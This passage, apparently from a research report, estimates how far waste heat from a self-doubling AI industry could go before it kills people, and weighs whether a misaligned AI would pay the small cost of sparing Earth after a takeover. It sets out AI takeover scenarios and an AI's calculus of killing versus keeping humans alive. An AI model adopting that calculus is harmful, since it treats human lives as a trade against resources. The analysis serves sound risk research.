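For a limit of 35 °C, this gives 11 °C of warming. Sherwood and Huber likewise estimate that most people live in places that would pass the limit at 11 to 12 °C of warming, and that the first small areas would pass it at about 7 °C. Later climate models suggest that parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia could occasionally pass it at 3 to 4 °C (*Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat under continued global warming*).

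The 35 °C limit overstates how much heat people can tolerate in practice. Sherwood and Huber point out that it applies to a naked person resting in the shade, soaked with water, in a gale. Researchers have since looked for a more realistic limit by putting volunteers in heated chambers and finding the point at which their body temperature starts to climb steadily.

Healthy young adults doing very little reach their limit of heat tolerance at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C in humid air, and at a lower one in hot, dry air, according to *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong et al., 2023). *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* (Wolf, Cottle et al., 2023) tested 51 young and 49 older people and found that the older ones tolerated less heat. A later trial, described in the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human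 heat tolerance*, also found limits below 35 °C, which Grist reports as 26 to 31 °C.

These trials measure when the body starts to overheat, not when it dies. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat in a changing climate* (Vanos et al., 2023) modelled death after six hours. In the shade, its limits were only about 1 °C below Sherwood and Huber's 35 °C limit in very humid air, but much lower in dry air. At 10% humidity, older adults would die within six hours if the air was hotter than about 46 °C, whereas the 35 °C limit implies that they could survive at more than 60 °C. The review *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* concludes that the chamber trials refine the 35 °C limit without contradicting it, because people in real conditions wear clothes, move about and have less wind to cool them.

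With a limit of 30.6 °C, the formula above gives 5.5 °C of warming, which fits reasonably well with projections by Vecellio and colleagues. If the world were 4 °C warmer than before industrialisation (2 to 3 °C warmer than now), about 2.7 billion people would spend the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days above the laboratory limit every year. The Yemeni port of Al Hudaydah would be above it for 2,400 hours a year.

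Many people would survive such heat. A healthy young adult can survive some hours above the laboratory limit, and an air-conditioned room removes the danger. But air conditioning would not protect crops or people who work outdoors, and any power cut could be deadly. People also die in much milder heat. Heatwaves in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010 killed tens of thousands of people, many of them old or ill, at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C, as *The existential risk space of climate change* notes.

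### From hardship to extinction

The table gives this report's estimates of how much disruption would be fatal. "Everyone" excludes people in sealed shelters with their own power and food. For heat, the table also shows how many times industry would have to double its energy use from today's level, if all the energy came from fuels or nuclear power on Earth. The lower number allows for climate feedbacks, and the higher one comes from Balbi and Lingam's simpler formula.

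| Disruption | Could kill most people | Could kill everyone | Confidence (most / everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss of sunlight | 5–8% | 6–9% if ice then spread to the equator; otherwise nearly all | Low / low |
| Loss of harvests from any cause | 60–75% for more than a year | Nearly all, if fish and factory-made food also ran out | Medium / high |
| Loss of fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and powered irrigation | Not alone, but enough with 5 °C of warming | Not alone | Medium / high |
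| Heat that ruins harvests | 11 °C of warming (8.5–10 doublings) | 18 °C (9–11 doublings) | Low / low |
| Heat that kills people directly | 5.5–12 °C (7.5–10 doublings) | 42 °C (9–12 doublings) | Medium / medium |

The 18 °C figure is especially rough because it extends Zhao's crop losses in a straight line until yields reach zero. Warming of 5.5 °C, the low end of the range for direct heat, would kill most people only if they had no way to keep cool. The number of doublings needed to kill everyone is uncertain mainly because climate models differ on when runaway warming starts.

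Only a few doublings of industry separate hardship from extinction. Another 3 °C of warming would cause widespread hardship, but most people would survive it. Industry would cause that much warming after 6.6 doublings if feedbacks are included, or 8 by the simpler formula. Three or four more doublings would make it too hot for anyone to live outdoors. They would take three or four months on the fast path, three or four years on the middle path, and more than a century on the slow path (own estimates, ignoring the delay while the sea warms).

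### Who would still be alive?

A famine that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million alive. The grain now in storage could feed them for more than 40 years, but it keeps for only 20 to 30, even in sealed, dry, cool stores. Wild sea fish supply about 0.5% of the world's calories, enough to feed 40 million people on fish alone (own estimates). Fish would also survive a loss of sunlight better than crops. In Xia's largest soot case, growth of the algae that feed sea life fell by 37%, while crops fell by about 90%.

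Some islands would do better than the rest of the world because the sea would keep them from cooling as much. In Xia's simulations, Australia could still feed its people in the largest soot case, because its wheat grew well in the cooler weather. In 2022 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries as refuges from a loss of sunlight, and Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. These countries might also have to feed large numbers of refugees.

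People could also make food without farms. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), whose researchers worked on Moersdorf's study, investigates foods for such emergencies, including seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen. ALLFED's Juan García Martínez and colleagues estimated that if people built factories around the clock, bacteria grown on natural gas could meet roughly a tenth of the world's protein needs within a year.

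But as Moersdorf and colleagues note, most of these foods need working industry. A person eats about 100 W of food energy. If factories turned electricity into food at 10% efficiency, feeding one person would take 1,000 W, and feeding a million would take the whole output of a large power station (own estimate). Survivors would have to keep that power station running, along with the workshops that made its spare parts.

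A sealed shelter has the same problem on a smaller scale. Rock would protect it well from surface heat, which takes about a century to penetrate 50 metres. Heat produced inside would be harder to remove. Growing food for 1,000 people with that much electricity would release a million watts of heat, which the shelter would have to pump into surroundings that were already hot (own estimates). The shelter could run for years on stored parts, but probably not for centuries.

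### When the disaster doesn't end

Stores and refuges work well against a temporary disaster. In Xia's simulations, the cold is worst in the first few years and has largely passed after about a decade. People with ten years of food could wait and then start farming again. If ten million survived and their numbers grew by 2% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 340 years (own estimate).

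If AI industry kept doubling, conditions would get worse every year. A shelter that could withstand twice as much waste heat as another would last only one doubling longer, which is a year on the middle path and a month on the fast path. Industry might also use the shelter's land for solar panels.

Industry run by people could hardly cause such a disaster, because it needs workers and customers. If a famine killed most people, mines and power stations would close and their waste heat would stop, although carbon dioxide already in the air would keep warming the Earth. An industry run and repaired by machines would keep running after most people died, so it could kill the survivors too.

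### If growth levels off

If industry stopped growing after six doublings, its waste heat would warm the Earth by up to about 2 °C, and most people would live. If it stopped after eight, the warming would be between 3 and 8 °C (own estimates). Billions might die, but others could survive near the poles, on high ground or by the sea.

Heat could start to kill most people after 7.5 to 10 doublings of the industry and everyone after 9 to 12. Mass death without extinction would therefore require growth to stop within the two or three doublings between those two points. An industry that could double 44 times before it used the Sun's whole output would be unlikely to stop there by chance.

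It might stop there, however, because solar panels would run out of land after a little over eight doublings, when the warming would be roughly 3.5 to 9 °C. If an AI had no other large source of energy on Earth and moved any further growth into space, conditions on Earth might stay at that level. Nearly all farmland would be gone and most people would starve, but some might survive by fishing or by living off small patches of land the machines had left.

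Those survivors would have to live that way permanently, since the climate and the farmland would not recover. A shelter stocked with food would only delay their deaths. To last for centuries, they would need somewhere outdoors that was cool enough to live in and could feed them without machines they could not replace.

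## How could industry expand and still leave Earth habitable?

An AI that wanted people to go on living normally could limit the heat its industry released on Earth and expand in space instead. One that cared less about this might block some sunlight so that its industry could release more heat, or let the outdoors become deadly and keep people in sealed buildings.

### A cap on heat

Freitas's limit of 10^15 W, 50 times today's energy use, is a reasonable cap. It comes to about 2 W per square metre of the Earth's surface, which would eventually warm the planet by 0.6 °C by Balbi and Lingam's formula, or by 1.5 °C with climate feedbacks, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. This extra warming would do real harm, but most people could live through it.

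People's present energy use would take up only 2% of the cap, leaving plenty of room for AI industry. But a limit on heat alone would not protect people's food. If all the power came from solar panels on the ground, the panels would cover about a sixth of all land, nearly three times the area of the Sahara (own estimate). The AI would have to keep the panels off farmland or use nuclear power. It would also have to avoid fossil fuels, whose carbon dioxide would keep trapping heat for centuries.

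The cap could fail if growth stopped too late. Industry on the middle path reaches 10^15 W in 2032. Overshooting by one year would eventually cause 3 °C of warming, including feedbacks, and overshooting by two years would cause 6 °C (own estimates). On the fast path, overshoots of one and two months would cause the same amounts of warming.

### Moving heavy industry off Earth

Once industry on Earth reached the cap, new factories and computers would have to go elsewhere. The Moon and Mercury have no living things to harm, and their weak gravity makes it easier to ship material out than from Earth. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes 3 million joules per kilogram and escaping Mercury's takes 9 million, compared with 63 million for Earth's (Harry 2026, *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*).

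Heat from industry on the Moon would hardly affect the Earth. Even if machines there gave off 10^17 W in all directions, only about 7×10^12 W would reach the Earth, less than 1% of the cap. But industry would soon outgrow the Moon. Panels covering its whole surface and turning 30% of sunlight into electricity would supply about 4×10^15 W, only two doublings above the cap. The same panels on Mercury, which is larger and much closer to the Sun, would supply about 5×10^16 W, between five and six doublings above the cap (own estimates). After that, industry would need collectors in orbit around the Sun.

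People would still need some industry on Earth, but computing could easily move off Earth because its results weigh nothing. Power beamed down from space would count towards the cap.

The plan depends on industry in space already being able to build most of what it needs when growth on Earth stops. Balbi and Lingam call it an open question whether a technological species could expand into space before it overheated its own planet. An AI could improve its chances by sending factories early, but whether it would bother depends heavily on how much time it would still lose.

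### Keeping the sunlight

An industry that kept growing in space would eventually surround the Sun with collectors. It could leave a gap for the Earth's light by giving up at most 0.7% of the Sun's output, but the gap alone would not keep the Earth habitable.

The collectors would also give off heat. If a complete swarm radiated equally in all directions, it would add 227 W of infrared per square metre to the Earth's normal sunlight, almost doubling what the planet absorbs now. About 24 W per square metre of extra heat was too much for a stable climate in Leconte and colleagues' model, so the swarm would have to keep roughly nine-tenths of its heat away from the Earth to avoid a runaway greenhouse, and 99% to stay within the equivalent of the 10^15 W cap (own estimates).

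Flat radiators could limit the heat reaching the Earth, because they give off almost no heat in the direction of their edges. Each would have to stay edge-on to the Earth as both moved. A radiator three degrees out of line would send the Earth about a tenth as much heat as one that radiated equally in all directions (own estimate), so the swarm would need constant fine steering. Peters similarly concluded that collectors outside the Earth's orbit would need some system to control the planet's temperature.

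The AI could also block the Sun completely and light the Earth artificially. Harry designed such a system for the distant future, when the Sun will be too bright for life on Earth. A shade would cover the whole Sun, and fusion plants floating in Jupiter's atmosphere would power an array of lasers 15 km across, producing light with nearly the same colours as sunlight. Relay stations sharing the Earth's orbit around the Sun would direct the beam so that days and seasons continue. The system would deliver 1.7×10^17 W. The design leaves out the more harmful ultraviolet light, so people would need to get vitamin D from food or pills.

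An AI with a swarm could power the lasers with captured sunlight instead of fusion. Either way, it would have to keep powering them forever, whereas a gap in the swarm would let sunlight through without any power supply. If the lasers stopped, the AI would have days or weeks to repair them before much of the land froze. Harry doubts that anyone could maintain a large swarm for very long periods, because it would need active guidance to stop one collision from causing many more.

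### Dimming the Sun to make room for heat

If industry stayed on Earth, a sunshade could offset some of the waste heat. Balbi and Lingam mention both this and moving the Earth further from the Sun. Moving the planet looks hopeless as a way to save time or energy. To offset 40 W per square metre of waste heat, the Earth would have to move about 10% further out, which would take at least 2×10^32 J (own estimate), about as much energy as taking the planet apart.

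A shade would need far less energy. The Earth absorbs 238 W of sunlight per square metre, so cancelling 40 W means removing

40/238 ≈ 17%

of it. Industry on Earth could then release 2×10^16 W, about 1,000 times today's energy use and 20 times the cap, with little change in the average temperature.

Offsetting greenhouse warming would take much less dimming, and researchers have designed sunshades to do it. Angel (2006), in *Feasibility of cooling the Earth with a cloud of small spacecraft*, proposed blocking 1.8% of sunlight from near the balance point about 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun. Marazzato, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Deflective Sunshades*, aimed for 1.7%, enough to offset about 2 °C of warming in a simple climate model. Sunlight pushes a shade away from the Sun, so a light shade has to sit closer to the Sun than the balance point, so that the Sun's stronger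 pull offsets the push. This puts the shade further from the Earth, so it has to be larger. *Deflective Sunshades* proposes reducing the push by tilting thin aluminium mirrors so that they deflect light past the Earth instead of reflecting it straight back. The paper's best design weighs 42.5 million tonnes, while a plain mirror facing the Sun would weigh about 280 million.

A shade's mass is proportional to the light it removes, and its radius is proportional to the square root of that light. Removing 17% of sunlight would therefore take a shade weighing between 425 million and 2.8 billion tonnes. The lighter design would be about 7,300 km across, more than half the width of the Earth, and would use about six years of the world's present aluminium production. Launching it from Earth would take nearly three million Starship flights, even if each carried 150 tonnes all the way (own estimates).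 It would be better to build it in factories on the Moon.

*A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (Borgue and Hein, 2021) proposes a sunshade made of clear films that bend light slightly instead of blocking it. It would weigh only about 620,000 tonnes. Marazzato and colleagues object that the grooves in one version of the film would be smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so the optics used to design them would not apply.

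An AI that could build a 17% shade might not need one. If the shade were a flat disc of solar panels with 20% efficiency, it would generate about 1.8×10^16 W, almost as much power as the industry whose heat it cancelled (own estimate). The AI could run that industry in space instead, without reducing the sunlight that reaches Earth. A shade makes more sense as a temporary measure, or as a repair after industry has already exceeded a safe limit.

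### Would crops grow under the shade?

Greenhouse growers commonly estimate that losing 1% of light reduces the harvest by 0.5% to 1%. By that rule, 17% shading would cut harvests by 8% to 17% (own estimate), well short of the 60% loss that would starve half of humanity if countries stopped trading food.

Field crops might suffer more. In 2018 Jonathan Proctor and colleagues studied harvests after the eruptions of El Chichón and Mount Pinatubo, which filled the stratosphere with reflective particles. They estimated that if similar particles were used to cool the Earth, the loss of light would harm crops about as much as the cooling helped them. A shade in space would have somewhat different effects, because particles scatter light as well as blocking it.

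A better shade would block mainly infrared. Plants use light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, and roughly half of the Sun's energy arrives at longer wavelengths. Blocking a third of that infrared would remove about 17% of sunlight without reducing the light plants use. Silicon solar panels can use light up to about 1,100 nanometres, so a shade that blocked three-quarters of the light beyond that wavelength would spare both crops and panels (own estimates, assuming the Earth absorbs infrared and visible light equally well).

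Seeley, Lutsko and Keith tested a filter of this kind in *Designing a radiative antidote to CO2* (2020), though their aim was to avoid the loss of rain that usually follows when a shade offsets greenhouse warming. They simulated a patch of air about 100 km across with four times the normal carbon dioxide, which trapped an extra 9.7 W per square metre. Dimming all sunlight evenly by 3.75% brought the temperature back to normal but left 2.2% less rain. Removing only a narrow band of infrared also brought the temperature back to normal, and rain changed by less than 0.2%.

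The filter worked because water vapour absorbs much of that band of infrared on its way down. Blocking the band therefore cools the air as well as the surface, which offsets the heat that carbon dioxide traps in the air. Seeley and colleagues call this a proof of principle, since their model had no continents or seasons. No available technology could filter sunlight this way at a reasonable cost, although researchers have made tiny metal particles that scatter only narrow bands of infrared.

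If a shade offset the machines' waste heat, the effect on rain would depend on how the machines were cooled. Rain comes from water that sunlight has evaporated, mostly from the sea, and a shade would reduce that evaporation. Machines cooled with seawater could replace the lost evaporation, but machines that heated the air directly would not. If a uniform shade cancelled 40 W per square metre of waste heat, the world's rain might decrease by about a quarter with air cooling, or increase slightly with seawater cooling. These are our own estimates, extended from Seeley and colleagues' results, and they are rough because the shade is more than four times as strong as the one they simulated.

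A shade would also need constant attention. *The search for a strategy for mankind to survive* (2008) explains that the balance point is unstable, so nothing pulls a drifting shade back. If the shade failed while industry kept releasing 40 W per square metre, the sea surface would warm by about 5 °C within a year. Harry suggests keeping folded spares on the Moon. Shutting down industry until the shade worked again would also remove the danger almost at once, but the AI would have to be willing to stop.

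### Protected regions

An AI that wanted most of the Earth's surface might set aside part of it for people. In Xia's simulations, half of today's harvest could feed everyone if people shared it carefully and gave none to animals. Growing that much would take about 8 million square kilometres of average farmland. That is slightly more than the area of Australia and about 5% of all land (own estimate), so industry would give up very little by leaving it alone.

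A reserve's borders would keep out mines and solar panels, but not heat. The air and sea spread warmth around the planet, so the reserve could be only a little cooler than other places at the same latitude. If panels covered all the land outside it, the Earth would still warm by roughly 3 to 9 °C (own estimate). Dimmer sunlight, long-lived pollutants and changes in rainfall would also reach the reserve, and rivers that flow in from outside could run dry.

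Reserves are therefore useful only with a limit on heat or a working sunshade. Under the 10^15 W cap, Earth would have room for the farms, panels on a sixth of the land, and a great deal of wild land. Without a cap, a reserve would protect people for only a few more doublings.

### Sealed habitats

People could survive on an Earth that was deadly outdoors if they had somewhere cool to live and enough artificial light to grow food. A person eats about 100 W of food energy. If lamps turn half of their electricity into light and crops turn 2% of that light into food, the lamps need

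100 / (0.5 × 0.02) = 10,000 W per person

For eight billion people, this comes to 8×10^13 W, which is four times today's world energy use but only 1/1,500 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. An industry 1,000 times as large as today's would use 0.4% of its power to supply that much. Each person would need about 40 square metres of crops under bright lamps. For everyone, that is about 320,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Germany, and stacking the crops in layers would reduce the land needed. Food made from bacteria grown on hydrogen might need as little as a tenth of the power, though few people would want to live on it (own estimates).

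If the air outdoors were 60 °C, pumping out the heat from the lamps would take roughly another 3,000 W per person (own estimate), and more if it were hotter. Past a certain point, it would be easier to house people in space. NASA's 1975 design for a space settlement of 10,000 people needed about ten million tonnes of material, nearly all of it lunar soil to block radiation. Housing eight billion people that way would use about one ten-millionth of the Moon (own estimate).

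Nobody has shown that a sealed habitat can support people for generations. In 1991 eight volunteers moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona with its own farm and small ecosystems. Within 16 months the oxygen in its air had fallen from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. An AI could probably solve such problems, but the people inside would depend on it for breathable air. A long power failure or a decision to stop paying for repairs would kill them.

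In this case humanity would survive, but nearly all other life on Earth would die out, including forests, reefs and wild animals, except for what the AI kept in tanks, zoos and seed banks. People would lose their homes and could live only in ways the habitat allowed. An AI might still choose this option because it would take fewer resources than looking after the whole planet. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research rank preserving the Earth as the most resource-intensive of three options, followed by preserving people's bodies and then preserving people as computer emulations.

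### People as computer emulations

An emulation would be a working copy of a person's brain run on a computer. Greenblatt guesses that keeping everyone as emulations might take about a trillionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, compared with somewhat less than a billionth for preserving the Earth. If each emulation used as much power as a living brain, about 20 W, eight billion of them would need 1.6×10^11 W. That is about three times what data centres use now, and 1/500 of the power needed to light sealed habitats (own estimates).

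Nobody knows how to make a working copy of a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map leaves out much of what the cells do.

Many people would not call this survival. The scan would probably destroy the brain, and nobody knows whether the copy would be conscious or whether it would be the same person. Greenblatt counts emulation without consent as death unless the person would accept it after thinking it over. Whoever ran the computer would also have complete control over the emulations and could alter, pause or delete them.

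### The options compared

The figures below are this report's estimates, except for Freitas's 10^15 W cap and the 1.7×10^17 W of artificial sunlight in Harry's design.

| Option | What it needs | What people keep | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on heat | Industry on Earth stops at 10^15 W, avoids farmland and burns no fossil fuels | Nearly everything, on an Earth up to 1.5 °C warmer | Growth stops too late |
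| Heavy industry off Earth | Factories in space that can build more of themselves | The same as under the cap | Space industry is not ready when the Earth reaches the cap |
| Gap in a swarm, or artificial sunlight | Up to 0.7% of the Sun's output for a gap, or 1.7×10^17 W of light; the swarm's heat must miss the Earth | Normal days, seasons and harvests | Collectors drift, radiators point the wrong way or lasers stop |
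| Sunshade that cancels 40 W per square metre | 425 million to 2.8 billion tonnes | Life outdoors, perhaps with smaller harvests and less rain | The shade drifts or breaks while industry keeps running |
| Protected regions | About 8 million square kilometres of farmland, plus a cap or a shade | Food and some wild land | Heat, dim light and pollution cross the border |
| Sealed habitats | 8×10^13 W for lighting, plus cooling | Their lives, but not the living world | Air, power or food supplies break down |
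| Computer emulations | Perhaps 1.6×10^11 W | Possibly their minds | The copies are not conscious, or their owner changes or deletes them |

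## Would keeping Earth habitable slow the expansion enough to matter?

Keeping Earth habitable would probably delay an AI's expansion by no more than a few years. An AI that was willing to wait would lose about a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. People could still die because of that small loss, since an AI that cares nothing about them would not accept it to keep them alive, and an impatient AI might not consider it small.

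### Guesses about the delay

In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by "more like a month than a year". He thought the delay depended heavily on how quickly the AI's technology advanced. People who share Soares and Yudkowsky's outlook expect much faster advances. Christiano thought their view implied a delay of hours or days, but he found that view implausible.

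In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. That estimate allows for people living in shelters on a ruined planet. In a reply to a reader, he guessed that preserving the Earth itself would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one.

These figures are personal judgements, and neither man has published a model to support them. Neither says how quickly he expects industry to double on Earth or in space, although the length of the delay depends mainly on those two rates.

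### A simple model

Suppose an AI stops expanding its industry on Earth at the 10^15 W cap, when it could have continued to 10^17 W. The number of doublings it gives up on Earth is

n = log₂(10^17 / 10^15) ≈ 6.6

It has to make those doublings in space instead. If industry doubles in a time T_E on Earth and T_S in space, the delay is

D = 6.6 × (T_S − T_E)

If industry doubles every month both on Earth and in space, there is no delay. If it doubles every month on Earth but every two months in space, the last 6.6 doublings take 13.2 months instead of 6.6, which delays the AI by 6.6 months. For Christiano's guess of a one-month delay to be right, each doubling could take only about four and a half days longer in space than on Earth (own estimate).

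The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on the difference between the two doubling times, and much less on the height of the cap. Nobody knows this difference, because no industry has ever doubled in space. In the 6.6-month case, a cap ten times lower would lengthen the delay to ten months. If doubling in space took a year instead of two months, the delay would be six years (own estimates).

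The swarm might double every eight and a half months, based on Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, which includes a five-year wait for working collectors. At that rate, an AI whose industry doubled every month on Earth would lose about four years by moving into space. But an AI that could build that quickly could probably shorten the five-year wait too. If it cut the wait to one year, the swarm would double every 2.3 months and the delay would be less than nine months. On the middle path, industry on Earth doubles only once a year, more slowly than the swarm, so moving into space would not delay the AI at all (own estimates).

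The formula also assumes that industry in space is already as large as industry on Earth when the AI reaches the cap. If the AI had sent only a 100-ton seed to the Moon at the start, and the seed had doubled at the same pace as industry on Earth, it would still be 21 doublings behind at that point. Catching up would take 21 months on the fast path and 21 years on the middle path.

An AI could avoid most of that wait by launching equipment in bulk. Suppose it has nothing in space when it reaches the cap, but then spends a tenth of its power on launches. If each kilogram takes as much energy to launch as it does on Starship and supplies 100 W in space, the AI adds E = 5.7×10^14 W of industry in space every year. What is already there also keeps growing at a rate g, so the total S changes at the rate

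dS/dt = gS + E

If industry doubles as fast in space as on Earth, S reaches 10^17 W later than industry on Earth would have, by about four months on the fast path and three and a half months on the middle path. The AI would have to launch nearly six billion tonnes a year, about two million times as much as the world launches now (own estimates). It would have enough energy to do this but would also need the rockets.

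These calculations probably overstate the delay. An AI that ignored the cap would still have to move into space soon after reaching 10^17 W, so it would face some of the same waiting later. Its machines on Earth would also give off about 200 W per square metre, and the heat would slow them down.

Sheltering people would take less time than saving the whole planet. Lighting and cooling sealed habitats for eight billion people would take about 10^14 W, a tenth of the industry's power at the cap. If building the habitats used up a tenth of the industry's equipment, growth would be delayed by about 0.15 of a doubling, which is five days on the fast path and two months on the middle path (own estimate). The AI would also need time to move everyone in. Greenblatt's guess of less than a month is therefore plausible if industry doubles every month, but looks too short if it doubles every year.

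### What a delay costs in galaxies

A delay permanently reduces the number of galaxies that can be reached, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Some galaxies are already so far away that light leaving Earth today would never reach them, and more pass that limit every year.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how fast this happens. Light that leaves today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That distance shrinks by about one light-year each year, measured on a scale that ignores the expansion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about

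3 / (16.5×10^9) ≈ 1.8×10^-10

or roughly one part in five billion. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach now, and about three of them slip away each year.

An AI's probes would travel more slowly than light, which would reduce the amount of matter they could reach but hardly change the fraction of it lost to a year's delay. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Ord finds that the fraction lost stays about the same at any speed above about 2% of the speed of light. His figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and they might be different if that model is wrong.

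Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably reduce the resources that AIs could eventually reach by "well less than one billionth". At Ord's rate, the loss is one part in 60 billion for a month's delay and one part in five billion for a year's, so Greenblatt is right about any delay he considers likely. The loss reaches a billionth after five years. The table applies Ord's rate to some of the delays from the simple model (own estimates).

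| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time in space | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | None | None |
| 1 month | 2 months | 6.6 months | 1 in 9 billion |
| 1 month | 8.5 months | 4.1 years | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 1 year | 8.5 months | None | None |
| 1 year | 2 years | 6.6 years | 1 in 750 million |

In the last row, the delay is far longer than either Christiano or Greenblatt expects, but the loss is still close to a billionth. Their view that the loss is tiny is therefore more reliable than their guesses about the length of the delay.

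A short delay would often lose the AI no galaxies. Galaxies come in groups held together by gravity, and a whole group passes out of reach at about the same time. If every group had 55 galaxies, as ours does, one group would pass out of reach about every 18 years, so a one-month delay would have about a 1 in 220 chance of losing the AI any galaxies. Stars also burn fuel while an AI waits, but this adds little to the loss. The Sun uses up about one part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year (own estimates).

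Delay would be by far the largest loss to an AI that kept Earth habitable. Ord estimates that the galaxies within reach contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so thousands of stars or more pass out of reach every second. An AI would lose less by giving up the Sun for ever than by delaying its expansion by one thousandth of a second (own estimate). It would lose even less by leaving a gap in a swarm to let sunlight through to Earth.

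Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, considers when humanity should set out for other galaxies and sees little reason to hurry. He thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or improved the chance of surviving until launch by the same amount. He argues that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters", rather than the number of galaxies. An AI that reasoned this way might well spend a year testing its probes for its own benefit, and it would give up even less by sparing Earth during a year it was going to wait anyway.

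The same reasoning would count against keeping people alive if doing so were risky. If their survival raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in five billion, the expected loss would be as large as from a year's delay. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

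### Why a low cost might not be enough

Yudkowsky argues that an AI has no reason to keep Earth habitable merely because it would lose little by doing so, just as Bernard Arnault's $170 billion gives him no reason to hand a stranger $77. Scaled to Arnault's fortune, the AI's loss from delaying its expansion would be about $3 for a month and about $34 for a year (own estimate).

Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to answer people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He agrees that an AI that wanted people to live could easily spare the resources, and notes that eight billion human bodies run on only about 800 billion watts. But he argues that human survival would then depend almost entirely on the AI wanting it, and very little on the AI's wealth. He argues separately that AIs would not want this.

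He also doubts that people could trade with an AI to keep their sunlight, since they would have to use the light to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. He compares this to trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77 when Arnault can buy one for less elsewhere. The same objection applies to trading for a delay, since people would have to offer the AI something it valued more than the galaxies it would lose by waiting.

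Christiano thinks an AI is unlikely to be completely indifferent to what happens to people, and it would give up so little by sparing them that even a slight preference for doing so would be enough. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more to protect the environment or to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. A month's delay would lose about 17 times that share, equivalent to $1,700 a year for the whole of humanity (own estimate). A slight preference could also work against people, if the AI would rather have them dead or changed.

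Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that an AI completely indifferent to humans would be dangerous, and that sparing Earth would require an AI to give up little. They disagree about whether an AI would care about humans at all, and knowing the length of the delay would not resolve that disagreement.

### Shares of a very large total

A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is still 20 galaxies. Whether an AI would give them up depends on whether it judges the loss as a share of its wealth or as an absolute amount.

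A reader who commented on the Redwood Research post imagined an AI that counts killing one person as a loss of 1 unit and being able to use one star as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for the AI as losing eight million stars. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to save people, because eight million stars are a tiny part of what it could reach.

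But Ord's figures imply that eight million stars pass out of reach in 13 seconds to 21 minutes (own estimate), so the AI in the example would refuse to wait a month. It would accept that delay only if it valued each human life thousands of times more, or cared less about each extra star once it had a great many.

Greenblatt has answered a similar objection. By slight caring, he means an AI's willingness to give up around a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however much it had, and he thinks people often care in this way. He suggests that even people who try to do the most good overall mostly wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI valuing only the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone.

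This weakens the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. It is not enough for the AI to prefer that people survive when this requires no sacrifice, because keeping Earth habitable would require one. Human survival would have to matter to the AI even when compared with everything it could gain from the rest of the universe. Many people care in that way, but nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would.

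### An AI that cannot wait

The loss of galaxies reflects how bad a delay is for an AI only if the AI values the distant future as much as the present. Greenblatt writes that a slight wish to save people might not be enough if a month's delay would lose the AI more than about one part in a million of what it values.

An AI would not have to be very impatient to pass that mark. Suppose it values anything that happens *t* years from now at e^(−rt) times its value today, where *r* is its yearly discount rate. Delaying everything by D years then costs it a fraction

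1 − e^(−rD) ≈ rD

of the total. For a month to cost one part in a million, *r* needs to be only 0.0012% a year. Economists who weigh up public projects often use rates of around 3%. At that rate, a month's delay costs 0.25%, about 150 million times as much as a patient AI would lose in galaxies (own estimates).

Other galaxies would hardly matter to an impatient AI. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light-years away. Even at a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, an AI would value it at only about a ten-trillionth of its value if it were available now (own estimate). An impatient AI would care mostly about what it could do soon with the resources near Earth, so it would mind a delay.

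Greenblatt gives two reasons why impatience might be less dangerous than it seems. An impatient AI has less to gain from taking over, because much of the value may have faded by the time it succeeds, and it would be more willing to accept a deal from humans instead. These are good arguments for an AI that discounts value by half each month. They are much weaker for one that discounts by 3% a year, because it would lose only about 3% of the value if a takeover took a year. Such an AI could be patient enough to plan a takeover but still unwilling to slow its expansion afterwards to keep Earth habitable.

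Fear of being destroyed could give an AI a reason to hurry, just as impatience could. If it thought it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed before it could spread beyond Earth, a month's delay would reduce the gain it could expect by about 0.08% (own estimate). A race between rival AIs could increase the loss from waiting.

### Wishes too small to act on

An AI might care a little about people and still never get round to saving them. Organisations neglect their smallest priorities in the same way, partly because even deciding to act on one takes effort. Greenblatt considers such neglect by an AI plausible but unlikely, and thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at acting on small priorities.

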